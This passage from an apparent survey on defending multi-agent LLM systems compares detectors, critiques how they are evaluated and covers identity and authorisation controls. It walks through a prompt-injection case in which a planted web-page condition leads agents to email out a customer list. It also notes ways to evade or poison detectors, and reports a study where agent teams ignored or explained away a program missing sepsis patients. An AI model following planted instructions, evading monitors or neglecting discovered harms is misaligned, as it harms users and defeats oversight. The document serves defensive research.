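An agent can choose its words to look innocent, but detectors can also examine the internal data its model produces. To generate each token, a language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, through dozens of layers. A-Trust, described earlier, uses the attention patterns of a separate model, while *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of the agents themselves.

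Their system, AcMAS, takes the hidden state in the final layer when the model generates the last token of a reply. This state draws on everything the agent has read and written up to that point. AcMAS first collects these states from attack-free runs, scales each to length 1, and averages them into a profile of normal reasoning. It then measures how far the direction of a new state lies from this profile:

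divergence = 1 − cosine similarity.

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent if its divergence exceeds 0.12.

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands, the normal profile was (1, 0), and the coder's hidden state was (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the divergence is 0.2 and AcMAS flags the coder.

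Instead of isolating the agent, AcMAS tries to restore it by moving its hidden state towards the profile. The correction grows from nothing at a divergence of 0.12 to full strength at 0.35. For the coder it is

(0.2 − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12) ≈ 0.35,

so AcMAS moves the state 35% of the way, to about (0.87, 0.39). The divergence is now about 0.09, which is within the normal range. The model then generates its reply again from the corrected state. At full strength, the correction would replace the state with the profile altogether, and with it whatever the state contained about the task at hand.

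Xu and colleagues compared AcMAS with the graph methods in synchronous teams, which work in rounds, and in asynchronous teams, where each agent starts whenever it has a task. The company's team is asynchronous, since the coder might run three times while the researcher waits for a page to load. Graph detectors such as G-Safeguard are designed for complete rounds, so the graph of an asynchronous team can differ greatly from the graphs they were trained on.

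The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged agents that really are compromised, with recall, the share of compromised agents that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

A detector that flags every compromised agent along with an equal number of honest ones has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous | Honest agents flagged, synchronous | Honest agents flagged, asynchronous |
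|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 4–6% | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 | 30–35% | 52–56% |

The ranges cover five sets of tasks. Xu and colleagues designed the attacks to resemble ordinary text, tool output or memories. G-Safeguard's results varied widely between runs.

G-Safeguard's AUC in the synchronous tests was still between 0.91 and 0.94, so it usually ranked compromised agents as more suspicious than honest ones. But at the threshold it used, it also flagged at least a fifth of the honest agents. The share of the team that was compromised ranged from zero to 40% in these tests, which may explain part of the difference from earlier results.

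Restoring agents also kept more teams working. In one set of tasks, five specialists had to find documents, select evidence and combine it into an answer. The team produced a final answer, right or wrong, in 96% of cases with AcMAS, but only in 68% with G-Safeguard and 66% with BlindGuard, because each specialist depended on the others. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy also returned almost to normal under AcMAS, and attacks succeeded in 2% to 5% of cases, compared with 85% to 91% without a defense.

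AcMAS has to read a model's hidden states and change them in the middle of a reply, so it requires open-weight models that the defender runs itself. Commercial models used over the internet usually return only text. Each model also needs its own profile, because the same hidden-state values mean different things in different models. Xu and colleagues suggest using AcMAS for the local agents in mixed teams, which often keep the most sensitive work in-house.

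About 50 attack-free runs were enough to build the profile. But the profile reflects the tasks in those runs. Detection got worse when Xu and colleagues moved AcMAS to a new kind of task, and improved once they added some attack-free runs of that task. In synchronous teams, AcMAS also updates its profile with the states of agents it classifies as normal. An attacker could try to use these updates to shift the profile gradually, and Xu and colleagues leave defenses against this to future work.

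### Following the spread back to its source

Once an attack has spread, the agent that behaves worst is often not the one where the attack began. If only the coder were isolated, the planted instruction would remain in the shared memory. Isolating every agent that repeated the instruction would remove honest agents that would work normally once it was deleted.

The INFA-Guard system distinguishes attackers from the members they infected, so that, for example, a malicious agent can be removed while an infected one is given a clean memory. PropGuard also tries to reconstruct the path of the infection.

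PropGuard builds a graph with a node for every agent in every round. Edges connect each agent's node to its node in the next round, and the sender of a message to the agent that uses it. A graph neural network first quickly checks the agents' replies alone and marks the most suspicious nodes. A language model, the inspector, then explores the graph from each marked node. At each step it can add a neighbouring node to its map of the suspected infection or stop. Its input goes well beyond the replies and also includes the messages each agent received, the agent's memories and the output of its tools.

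Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks in which they knew the true path. They rewarded it for maps that matched this path and deducted a small amount for every node it added, so that it wouldn't include the whole team.

PropGuard next examines every node on the map to decide whether it is harmful and, if so, whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. It treats a harmful node as a source if no harmful node comes before it. PropGuard then repairs the sources, for example by deleting a planted instruction or cleaning a memory, and has the agents downstream redo their work in the original order.

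In the company's case, the inspector might start from the coder's message to the mailer. The coder's records contain a note from the shared memory, which leads back to the researcher on Monday. The researcher's records contain the web page, and nothing harmful comes before that, so PropGuard removes the instruction there. The researcher writes a new summary, the coder produces the price table, and the mailer sends it to the finance department.

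This repairs the team's records but doesn't recall a list that the mailer has already sent. Redoing work can also cause new problems when it includes actions in the outside world. If the mailer had also placed an order on Tuesday, it might place the order again, so someone has to tell the system which steps are safe to repeat.

Yan and colleagues compared PropGuard with INFA-Guard, G-Safeguard and others on five attack settings. In chains and trees, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 52% without a defense, from 11% to 27% with G-Safeguard, from 7% to 30% with INFA-Guard and from 6% to 18% with PropGuard. PropGuard had the lowest rate in all ten cases. INFA-Guard did worst on mathematics problems in a tree, where attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defense.

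PropGuard's advantage was not always visible in the team's overall results. In tests of prompt injection against a chain of agents answering common-sense questions, PropGuard lowered the share of agents that went wrong to 16.0%, compared with 26.7% for G-Safeguard. But both systems protected the overall task in 75.0% of cases, compared with 46.7% without a defense.

A system called SAIGuard acts earlier, checking each message before delivery. If it classified the coder's request as harmful, the request would never reach the mailer, and there would be no spread to trace. However, the check delays every message, including the great majority that are harmless. A platform can also hold messages back according to fixed rules, without deciding whether the sender is compromised.

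### Access, cost and false alarms

The methods differ in what they require from the defender and in what they do to an agent they flag.

| System | Access needed | Extra work | Effect on a flagged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Messages and topology; labelled attacks for training | Small network after each round | Others no longer receive its messages |
| BlindGuard | Messages and topology; attack-free runs | About 2 seconds over three rounds | It can neither send nor receive |
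| XG-Guard | As for BlindGuard | Also encodes every token | It can neither send nor receive |
| AgentXposed | Conversation, and a way to question agents | Several rounds of questions | It gets a reminder of its role or leaves the team |
| PeerGuard | Written reasoning | One round of mutual checks | Peers challenge its answer |
| AcMAS | Hidden states; about 50 attack-free runs | About 3 milliseconds per reply, 185 per correction | It answers again from a corrected state |
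| PropGuard | Messages, memories and tool output; simulated attacks for training | Inspector model, diagnosis and repeated work | The system repairs the source and repeats later steps |

The two detectors with measured delays add little to the agents' own running time. In Miao and colleagues' tests, three rounds of conversation took 0.53 minutes without BlindGuard and 0.56 with it. Methods that call a language model again need more computation, and the number of checks in PeerGuard grows quickly with the size of the team. If every agent checks every other, two agents need 2 checks and ten agents need 90.

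Access is often the tighter limit. If the coder runs on another company's machines and communicates over A2A, the customer can still question it but can't read its hidden states or clean its memory. The customer also can't see messages between the coder and other agents on the supplier's side, so any graph it draws will have gaps. PropGuard could trace the infection only as far as the boundary of the supplier's system.

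Even a low false positive rate adds up across a team. If a detector wrongly flags each honest agent 5% of the time, roughly AcMAS's rate, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of four honest agents in about 19% of checks. At the 45% rate that Xu and colleagues measured for G-Safeguard in one of the asynchronous tests, that rises to 91% of checks.

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. If BlindGuard wrongly isolates the mailer, the finance department doesn't get its table, because no other agent can send email. If AcMAS wrongly corrects the mailer, the department still gets the table, a fraction of a second later and perhaps with a slightly worse covering note. A defender who uses a mild response can therefore tolerate the extra false alarms from a more sensitive detector.

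But a mild response leaves the agent in the team. If the coder's supplier built it to steal customer lists, it will try again, and the detector would have to catch it every time. The company could repair an agent after the first alarm and remove it if the detector flags it again while its memory is clean.

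## How far can reported detection results be believed?

Removing an agent after an alarm makes sense only if the alarm is probably right. The chance that it is right depends on both how good the detector is and what share of agents are compromised.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, as an illustration, that a platform runs 10,000 agents and 10 of them are compromised. A detector catches 95% of the compromised agents and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It raises

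0.95 × 10 + 0.02 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209

alarms, of which fewer than 5% are right. Honest agents outnumber compromised ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more alarms than the attacks do.

The same detector looks much better when more agents are compromised:

| Compromised agents out of 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
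| 3,750 | 3,563 | 125 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |

The first row matches the usual test. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used teams of eight agents with three (37.5%) under attack, following the work on G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard.

Precision and F1 depend on the share of agents that are attackers, so a test with many attackers inflates both. Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS with up to 40% of agents compromised. On mathematics problems in synchronous teams, it caught 95% of compromised agents and flagged 5% of honest ones, and 95% of its alarms were right. At the same two rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right on the platform with 10,000 agents.

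The AUC doesn't depend on the share of compromised agents, but it summarises a detector's performance at every possible threshold, including those that produce far more false alarms than any platform could handle.

Nobody knows what share of deployed agents is compromised, and one poisoned web page read by many agents could move a platform from the last row of the table towards the first within an hour. The platform's operator therefore needs to know how the detector performs both when few agents are compromised and when many are.

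### What 44 evaluations measured

Readers often can't work out what share of the agents in a published test were malicious. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is evaluating the security of language-model teams, and only 18 report exactly how many agents took part. The audit doesn't cover most papers that introduce a detector, but those papers have some of the same problems.

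In 42 of the 44 works, the team is fixed before the run starts. The other two let agents create a few new agents under a single administrator. These evaluations therefore provide almost no evidence about open systems, where unknown agents join during a task and a removed agent may return under another name.

Thirteen works calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same thing. Suppose the planted instruction spreads from the researcher to the coder, and a person then stops the mail. Two of the company's four agents have followed the instruction, so the attack success rate is 50% per agent. No customer data has left the company, so the rate is 0% per run.

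Three papers tested G-Safeguard against false memories based on the same dataset, PoisonRAG, and reported very different results. Xu and colleagues counted attacks that achieved their goal, and G-Safeguard cut the rate from 87% to 6%. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, counted agents that gave malicious or wrong answers, and the rate fell from 38.3% to 18.0%. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, the rate fell only from 51.2% to 39.7%. The tests also used different models and topologies, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from how they counted. But a reader of only one of these papers could conclude that G-Safeguard almost solves the problem or that it barely helps.

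An attack on a team of agents may also succeed for reasons unrelated to teamwork. Suppose a single agent with web access, the customer files and an email account would also have sent the list after reading the planted instruction. The company would then need a model that resists such instructions, and might gain little from monitoring messages between agents. Of the 21 works that study effects which could also arise with one agent, only six compare the team with a single agent. The other 15 show that the attack works against a team without establishing whether using a team made things worse.

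Some effects, such as collusion, need several agents. Researchers can study these effects by changing how the agents are connected, for instance by removing one channel, and comparing the results. Yang and colleagues found such a comparison in 12 of the 36 works that study these effects.

Of the twenty works that used full execution traces, which are complete logs of what the agents did, only Agent-BOM provides an explicit graph of which events depended on which. A log can record that the researcher read a web page on Monday and that the coder attached the customer list on Tuesday, without showing that one led to the other. Even a dependency graph doesn't prove causation, so Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run with the suspected cause removed. If the coder still attaches the list when the note is deleted from the shared memory, the company has to look for another cause.

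### Attacks, models and teams that are new to the detector

New kinds of attack are a serious problem for detectors, as Miao and colleagues found when they tested G-Safeguard on attacks it wasn't trained for. Stealthier attacks generally lower the scores of earlier detectors too. If planted text imitates the format and style of honest messages, a detector that looks for unusual messages has fewer differences to detect.

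In Shi and colleagues' tests with false memories, G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard left the attack success rate at 39% to 40%. SAIGuard, the researchers' own system, cut it to 3.4%. Papers that introduce a detector usually report that it beats older ones, but the detector's developers also choose the attacks and know best how to set up their own system. SAIGuard's lead may shrink when someone else chooses the attacks.

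A defense that works with one model can fail with another. Zhou and colleagues tested an earlier defense called Inspector, which adds an agent that reviews and corrects the other agents' messages. Against prompt injection on common-sense questions, it cut the attack success rate from 59.3% to 26.9% in teams running GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% in teams running Qwen3-235B. G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard, which rely on trained graph networks, worked with both models.

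Changing the model can matter as much as adding a defense. Without any defense, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 14.3% against Qwen3-235B. G-Safeguard cut the success rate against GPT-4o-mini teams to 13.1%, about the same as for undefended Qwen3 teams. But Qwen3 was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini to prompt injection on common-sense questions, so neither model is safer against every attack.

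Larger teams seem to be less of a problem. Zhou and colleagues applied INFA-Guard to teams of 20 and 50 agents without retraining it. After three rounds, about 9% of agents in each team behaved badly, compared with 20.9% and 17.3% without a defense. But these agents worked in rounds, and the graph detectors that Xu and colleagues tested did much worse when agents worked asynchronously.

Thresholds can also be hard to reuse on a new team of agents. When Xu and colleagues lowered AcMAS's threshold from 0.12 to 0.08, the false positive rate rose to 12%, and when they raised it to 0.16, AcMAS missed 15% of compromised agents. A company whose honest agents differ from one another a little more than the tested agents did would have to find its own threshold.

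### Good scores for the wrong reason

A detector can do well on a test by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, looked for such shortcuts in tests of ordinary agent failures. One task was to find tools that an agent had access to but didn't need. In one of the six data sources, the tool the agent needed always came first in the list. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unneeded tools without a mistake. The rule used no information about what the tools did, so a perfect score on that source is little evidence that a detector can recognize unneeded tools.

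Another shortcut was run length. In SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks, failed runs tended to be shorter. Information about how an agent's steps depend on one another raised the AUC for predicting failure by 0.147 compared with a simple model of run length, but the gain disappeared with a more flexible model of length. On a second collection, tau-bench, a gain of about 0.045 remained with either model.

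Zhao and colleagues also adapted G-Safeguard to predict failures in SWE-Gym. Its average AUC was 0.824, compared with 0.819 for a much simpler linear model, a difference too small to show that either was better. G-Safeguard was built to find attacked agents, and it may still outperform a simple model at that task. But papers on attack detection should include equally simple baselines, such as the ranking by raw text embeddings that Miao and colleagues compared with BlindGuard.

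### Can agents police one another?

Some defenses rely on agents to notice when another agent misbehaves. This works only if the agents look for problems and act on what they find. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents do this in teams with no malicious members.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars. These goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. To catch 95% of the cases among the 100 test patients, the program had to treat at least 27 people at 4,000 dollars each. Discharging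 the other 73 cost 500 dollars each, which brought the average to at least 1,445 dollars.

Teams of agents usually caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a system that recommended news articles and was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents on this task was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

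Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed sick patients. Teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. Agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people. In agents, it can be a side effect of following instructions, because each coder had been assigned one part of the program and stuck to it.

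Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, but the model that read the logs also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgments. The evidence from the news task was weaker, because the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

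Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by having coders review each other's work, assigning separate reviewers and having the project manager review everything. None of these worked reliably, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped some teams on the sepsis task.

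The best remedy combined two changes. The project manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed that coder to change any file. It also wrote down the safety requirements for the whole team before dividing up the work. With both changes, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. They also did so on the news task with every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points.

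In the company's team, the mailer might notice that a customer list is an odd attachment for a price comparison and send it anyway, because checking attachments isn't part of its job. The company could make one agent responsible for comparing every outgoing file with the original request. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and didn't include adversaries. An attacker who took over a safety lead that can change any file would be more dangerous than one who took over an ordinary coder. The safety lead would be safer if it could stop an action but not change other agents' work.

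### What a weak detector is still good for

An alarm can prompt an investigation instead of automatic removal. On the platform with 10,000 agents, investigating all 209 alarms would turn up a compromised agent in about one case out of 22, while checking agents at random would find one in 1,000. At ten minutes per case, the alarms would take about 35 hours to investigate, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all the agents. If 35 hours is still too much, staff can start with the highest scores.

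In CatchBench, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive mistake in 45% of 126 failed runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45% to 50%. That isn't accurate enough to repair a system automatically, but it gives an investigator a place to start. A much cheaper method that doesn't use a language model can also produce a useful shortlist. Its top three suggestions included the decisive step about 10 percentage points more often than those of a rule based only on the step's position.

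A platform can also combine detectors. Suppose it adds a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both flag an agent. If their errors are independent, they will together flag

0.95² × 10 ≈ 9 compromised agents

and

0.02² × 9,990 ≈ 4 honest ones.

About 69% of alarms are now correct, up from 4.5%, but the platform misses one in ten compromised agents, up from one in twenty.

A second detector helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 100 honest agents remain flagged and only 8% of the alarms are right. BlindGuard and XG-Guard, for example, both use SentenceBERT to turn replies into embeddings, so an unusual but honest reply could easily trigger a false alarm in both. A second detector is more likely to help if it uses different evidence, such as a model's hidden states or the origin of a file.

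### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would start with the number of false alarms that the platform can handle, then measure how many attacks the detector catches within that limit. For half of the alarms to be right on the platform with 10,000 agents, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent checks of honest agents, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate of 0.1% or lower would therefore take about 3,000 checks without a false alarm. With five honest agents per run and one check of each, that means 600 runs without an attack, or more if false alarms tend to occur together.

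Some of the test attacks should come from people who know how the detector works and have had time to experiment with it. Some attacks, models, tasks and topologies should be new to the detector, and the developers shouldn't adjust its threshold after seeing the results. Agents should join and leave during the test, and some should belong to other organisations. Researchers should also compare the detector with simple rules, such as flagging the longest message, and compare the team with a single agent that has the same tools. They should repeat the test and report how much the results vary. In Xu and colleagues' synchronous tests, G-Safeguard's F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a single run could have given a very high or very low score.

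The labels also need checking. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in recorded runs and set conditions that the data had to meet before they would treat it as evidence, including that no simple rule could spot the edits and that people had confirmed the faults were real. Neither of their two datasets met all the conditions, and in one, a simple rule could find every edit.

Finally, anyone reporting results should state what counts as a successful attack, whether the detector raised the alarm before or after the harm, and how much legitimate work the defense disrupted. A company can measure much of this on its own platform. It can run the detector for a month without letting it block anything, have staff plant harmless test instructions at times the operators don't know, and count how many the detector finds and how many of its other alarms are false.

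## What can a platform do about an agent that no detector catches?

If a month of testing shows that the company's detector misses one in five planted instructions, the platform has to limit the harm that unflagged agents can do. It can check who an agent is, how much authority it has received, where its data came from and what its programs can access, all without judging whether the agent is honest.

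### A chain of valid handoffs

Suppose a web page about supplier prices includes an email address for a "verification desk" and a notice that quotes become final only after the buyer's customer list arrives there. The honest researcher includes this in its summary as one of the supplier's conditions. The planner needs a final quote, so it adds a step to its plan and tells the mailer to send the list. Every handoff passes the obvious check, as is typical of control-flow hijacking.

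| Handoff | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to researcher | May the researcher read this page? | Yes, reading the web is its job |
| Researcher to planner | Is this a team member reporting on its assigned task? | Yes |
| Planner to mailer | May the planner assign email tasks? | Yes |
| Mailer to outside address | May the mailer send files by email? | Yes |

A detector that reads messages may find nothing odd either, because the mailer gets short, polite orders from the planner every day. The fault appears only when someone traces the order back to its origin. The employee asked for a price comparison, which gave the team no authority to release customer data. The idea of releasing it came from someone who wrote a web page and had no authority over the company. Security researchers call a program in the mailer's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority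 on behalf of someone who has none.

In the attacks of this kind that Yang and colleagues reviewed, requests repeatedly lost their origin, purpose or scope on the way. Here the researcher's summary caused this loss by turning a stranger's demand into a plain statement about the supplier. Yang and colleagues also warn that blocking one step doesn't block the whole path. If a filter stops the researcher's message to the planner, the planner may still read the same condition in the shared memory.

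### Proving who an agent is

Many companies already use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software, to give identities to ordinary server programs. When a program starts, a trusted service on its machine checks details such as the account that runs it and the software image it came from. If these details match a registered entry, the service issues a short-lived certificate with a name such as "company.example/agents/mailer", so the program needs no permanent password that an attacker could steal.

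*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that agents reuse SPIFFE and other existing standards. When an agent acts for a user, the platform would keep the user's identity attached to the request, use it in access decisions and record it in the audit log.

A certificate proves that the request comes from the company's own mailer. Like a signature on an agent's code, it stays valid after the mailer follows a planted instruction.

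When an agent comes from another company, the client can check the signature on its A2A agent card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client fetches the public key from an address that comes with the signature. The client should also check that this address belongs to the expected company, because an impostor could sign a false card with its own key and direct the client to that key.

AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, wraps the card in a credential that names its issuer. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cautions that verifying this credential shows only where it came from. The client still has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

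A listing in a registry may offer less assurance than users expect. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that the MCP registry required publishers to prove control of a code repository or web domain, but did not review their code or scan it for malware. The paper also reports two unofficial packages on Python's public package index whose names suggested they were Slack's own MCP server, though Slack had none at the time.

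A publisher can also release an honest server, wait until people depend on it, and then add malicious code in an update. In one case that Errico and colleagues cite, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark secretly copied every message to an attacker. A company can protect itself with a private registry of reviewed versions, but each review also delays updates that fix security flaws.

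### Passing on less authority at each step

Once the platform knows which agent is making a request, it must decide what that agent may do for this task. Many platforms use OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without the owner's password. An authorisation server issues a token that lists what its holder may do and when the token expires. An extension called token exchange lets a program trade its token for one suited to a helper.

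Suppose an employee asks the planner to book a flight to a supplier for at most $400. The planner uses a booking agent run by a travel company, and the booking agent uses a payment agent. At each step the authorisation server issues a token with narrower permissions.

| Holder | Permitted action | Limit | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Find and buy one flight | $400 | 1 day |
| Booking agent | Buy one flight to Lyon on May 12 | $400 | 1 hour |
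| Payment agent | Pay the chosen airline once | $352 | 10 minutes |

If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sets of actions that the three tokens permit, the rule is

A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃.

Each holder can pass on some or all of its authority but can't add to it. If an instruction planted in a web page leads the booking agent to reserve a $150 hotel room as well, the payment fails even if no one notices the instruction. The price is below $400, but the token covers only flights.

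Narrowing each token separately isn't enough to protect a budget. If the planner gets a $400 token for each of two booking agents working in parallel, both tokens stay within the planner's limit, but the agents could spend $800 together. To prevent this, the planner has to divide the budget between them, or a server that handles every payment has to deduct each payment from a shared balance.

Token exchange also doesn't guarantee that the new token has narrower permissions, because the authorisation server's own policy determines what it permits. A token can list the agents that held authority earlier in the chain, but under the standard a server bases its decision only on the current holder and the user it acts for. Although the list helps an investigator trace the chain afterwards, it doesn't stop an agent from using a token that was too broad when the server issued it.

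AGNTCY describes a token that would be valid for only one A2A task, action and resource. The holder would also have to prove that it has a particular secret key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Its current system lets administrators list the tools each agent may call and require a person's approval for some of them. These permissions apply whatever the agent's task. If the mailer is allowed to send attachments for the monthly newsletter, it can also send them during a price comparison.

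Even a narrow token doesn't ensure that two agents understand a request the same way. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a flight to Springfield, which could be in Illinois or Massachusetts. MCP and A2A check that a message has the right form, but have no built-in step for resolving this ambiguity. A token for one flight under $400 would allow either booking. Naming the airport in the token would limit the booking to one city, but it could be the wrong city if the planner misunderstood the employee.

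### What MCP and A2A leave open

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists stricter authorisation among the changes in the latest version of MCP, released on July 28, 2026. Authorisation is still optional, however, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Developers who support it for servers on the web should follow rules based on OAuth, but a local server, which runs on the user's own computer, gets its credentials from its environment.

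Under the OAuth rules, a client must name the server it wants a token for. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on. If the researcher connects to a malicious price-lookup server, that server receives a token for itself but can't use it to open the company's file store.

The rules encourage clients to start with few permissions and request more when a server refuses an operation. Each new request should include the client's earlier permissions so that it keeps them. The coder might need to read files on Monday, write them on Tuesday and delete them on Wednesday. Its token would then allow all three on Thursday, even if that day's task only requires reading. Keeping earlier permissions saves the user from approving them repeatedly, but it works against the narrowing in the flight example. A platform can avoid the build-up by starting each task with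 a new token.

The July version also removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument. These identifiers can end up in an agent's messages or in the shared memory, and anyone who reads the memory could copy them. The server should therefore check that the caller has a right to the data behind the identifier.

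A2A reached version 1.0.1 in May 2026. AGNTCY explains that an agent must check the caller's authority on every operation, including requests to list, read or cancel tasks. An agent can also pause a task to ask for authorisation. If another agent assigned the task, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request on, until it reaches a person.

This could have stopped the mailer from sending the customer list. The mailer and the planner would have paused, and the employee would have seen a request to send customer data to an unknown address. The employee knew the task was a price comparison, which the mailer couldn't infer from the order alone.

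But A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, so developers, credential issuers or protocol extensions have to define these. The specification does rule out assuming that an approval also covers later messages in the same task.

An A2A request also has no standard field for the operation the sender wants. The agent card lists skills and the permissions each requires, but the request describes the work in free-form content. A monitor between two companies might have to determine whether "make sure the supplier's desk has what it needs" involves customer data. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The recipient could use this declaration only to reduce what the sender may do, because a dishonest sender might otherwise claim extra authority.

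In practice, many MCP servers have lacked basic protection. Errico and colleagues cite the security company Knostic, which found more than 1,800 servers on the public internet without authentication. They also describe a flaw in mcp-remote, a package with more than 437,000 downloads, that let a malicious server run code on the computers of people who connected to it. A bug in the MCP service of Asana, a project-management software company, exposed some customers' data to other customers. These cases predate the 2026 rules, but those rules wouldn't protect a server whose owner leaves authorisation off.

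A2ASecBench, a benchmark for A2A, tests attacks at different stages of the protocol over a limited number of steps. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) introduces Agent-Canary-MAS, a benchmark with longer tasks in which the attacker has only an ordinary participant's privileges. It follows an attack through admission, delegation and shared task records to a confirmed effect on the task. Following the attack this far matters for failures like the one in the example, where the first three handoffs do no visible damage.

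### Checking messages and labelling data

A platform that controls the channels between agents can put a reference monitor on those channels. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this by restricting agents to structured messages. An agent fills in fixed fields, such as a patient's name and phone number, and can send only the kinds of message its role allows. Before a message or tool call takes effect, the monitor checks it against a policy. The monitor can then block the action, blank out certain fields, or allow the action and log a warning.

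Maris policies can refer to earlier events. The company could use this rule:

send(file, address) → a person approved(file, address) within the last hour.

The arrow means the first event is allowed only if the second has happened. The mailer's order breaks the rule because nobody approved sending the customer list to that address.

Cui and colleagues tested Maris on teams for hospital outreach, supply-chain planning and travel booking, with 20 tasks per team. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the hospital team, every agent saw the whole group chat. A compromised agent that didn't need patient data obtained it in 80% of tasks when it only listened and in 75% when it also planted requests. In the travel team, a compromised hotel agent obtained private details from the flight booking in every task. Maris cut all these rates to zero, and the teams still completed every task in these tests.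 It increased running time by 1% to 9%.

Zero violations in 20 tasks would be weak evidence for a detector that makes random mistakes, but it is stronger evidence for a rule that blanks out the phone-number field, because the rule works the same way every time. The remaining danger is data that the rule doesn't recognise, such as a phone number in a field for general comments.

Writing the rules is also hard for people who don't know formal logic. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o write two policies ten times each. All 20 versions caught the test violations, but one also blocked legitimate work because it was missing a pair of quotation marks.

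A rule about the customer folder no longer protects the list if the coder copies it into a new file called "prices". Information-flow labels address this by staying with the data, including any copies and summaries. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent, outside source and piece of information a number. Lower numbers mean more trusted and more sensitive. An agent may use information whose number matches its own. If the information has a higher number, the agent can read it but can't act on it without approval from a trusted verifier. The agent can't read information with a lower number.

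Suppose the web page has level 3, the mailer level 2 and the customer list level 1. If the researcher's summary and the planner's order both keep the page's label, the order reaches the mailer as level 3. The mailer can't act on it until the verifier has checked that it is safe and relevant to the task. The mailer also can't open the customer list, though the verifier could release a reduced version, such as the number of customers in each country.

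A single number can't represent both how secret a piece of data is and how trustworthy it is. An email from a customer, for example, might contain both private medical details and a planted instruction. The private details require a low number, but the email's uncertain origin requires a high one. Systems that label secrecy and trustworthiness separately avoid this conflict, but they need more complicated rules.

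Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW with ten models on 332 scenarios involving deceptive web pages, applications and system screens. The models took unsafe actions in 56–79% of scenarios without SAFEFLOW and in none with it, and the share of correctly completed tasks rose from 5–31% to 92–99%. However, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. Each scenario also gave an agent just one image and an instruction, so the results don't show whether labels persist when several agents rewrite the same information.

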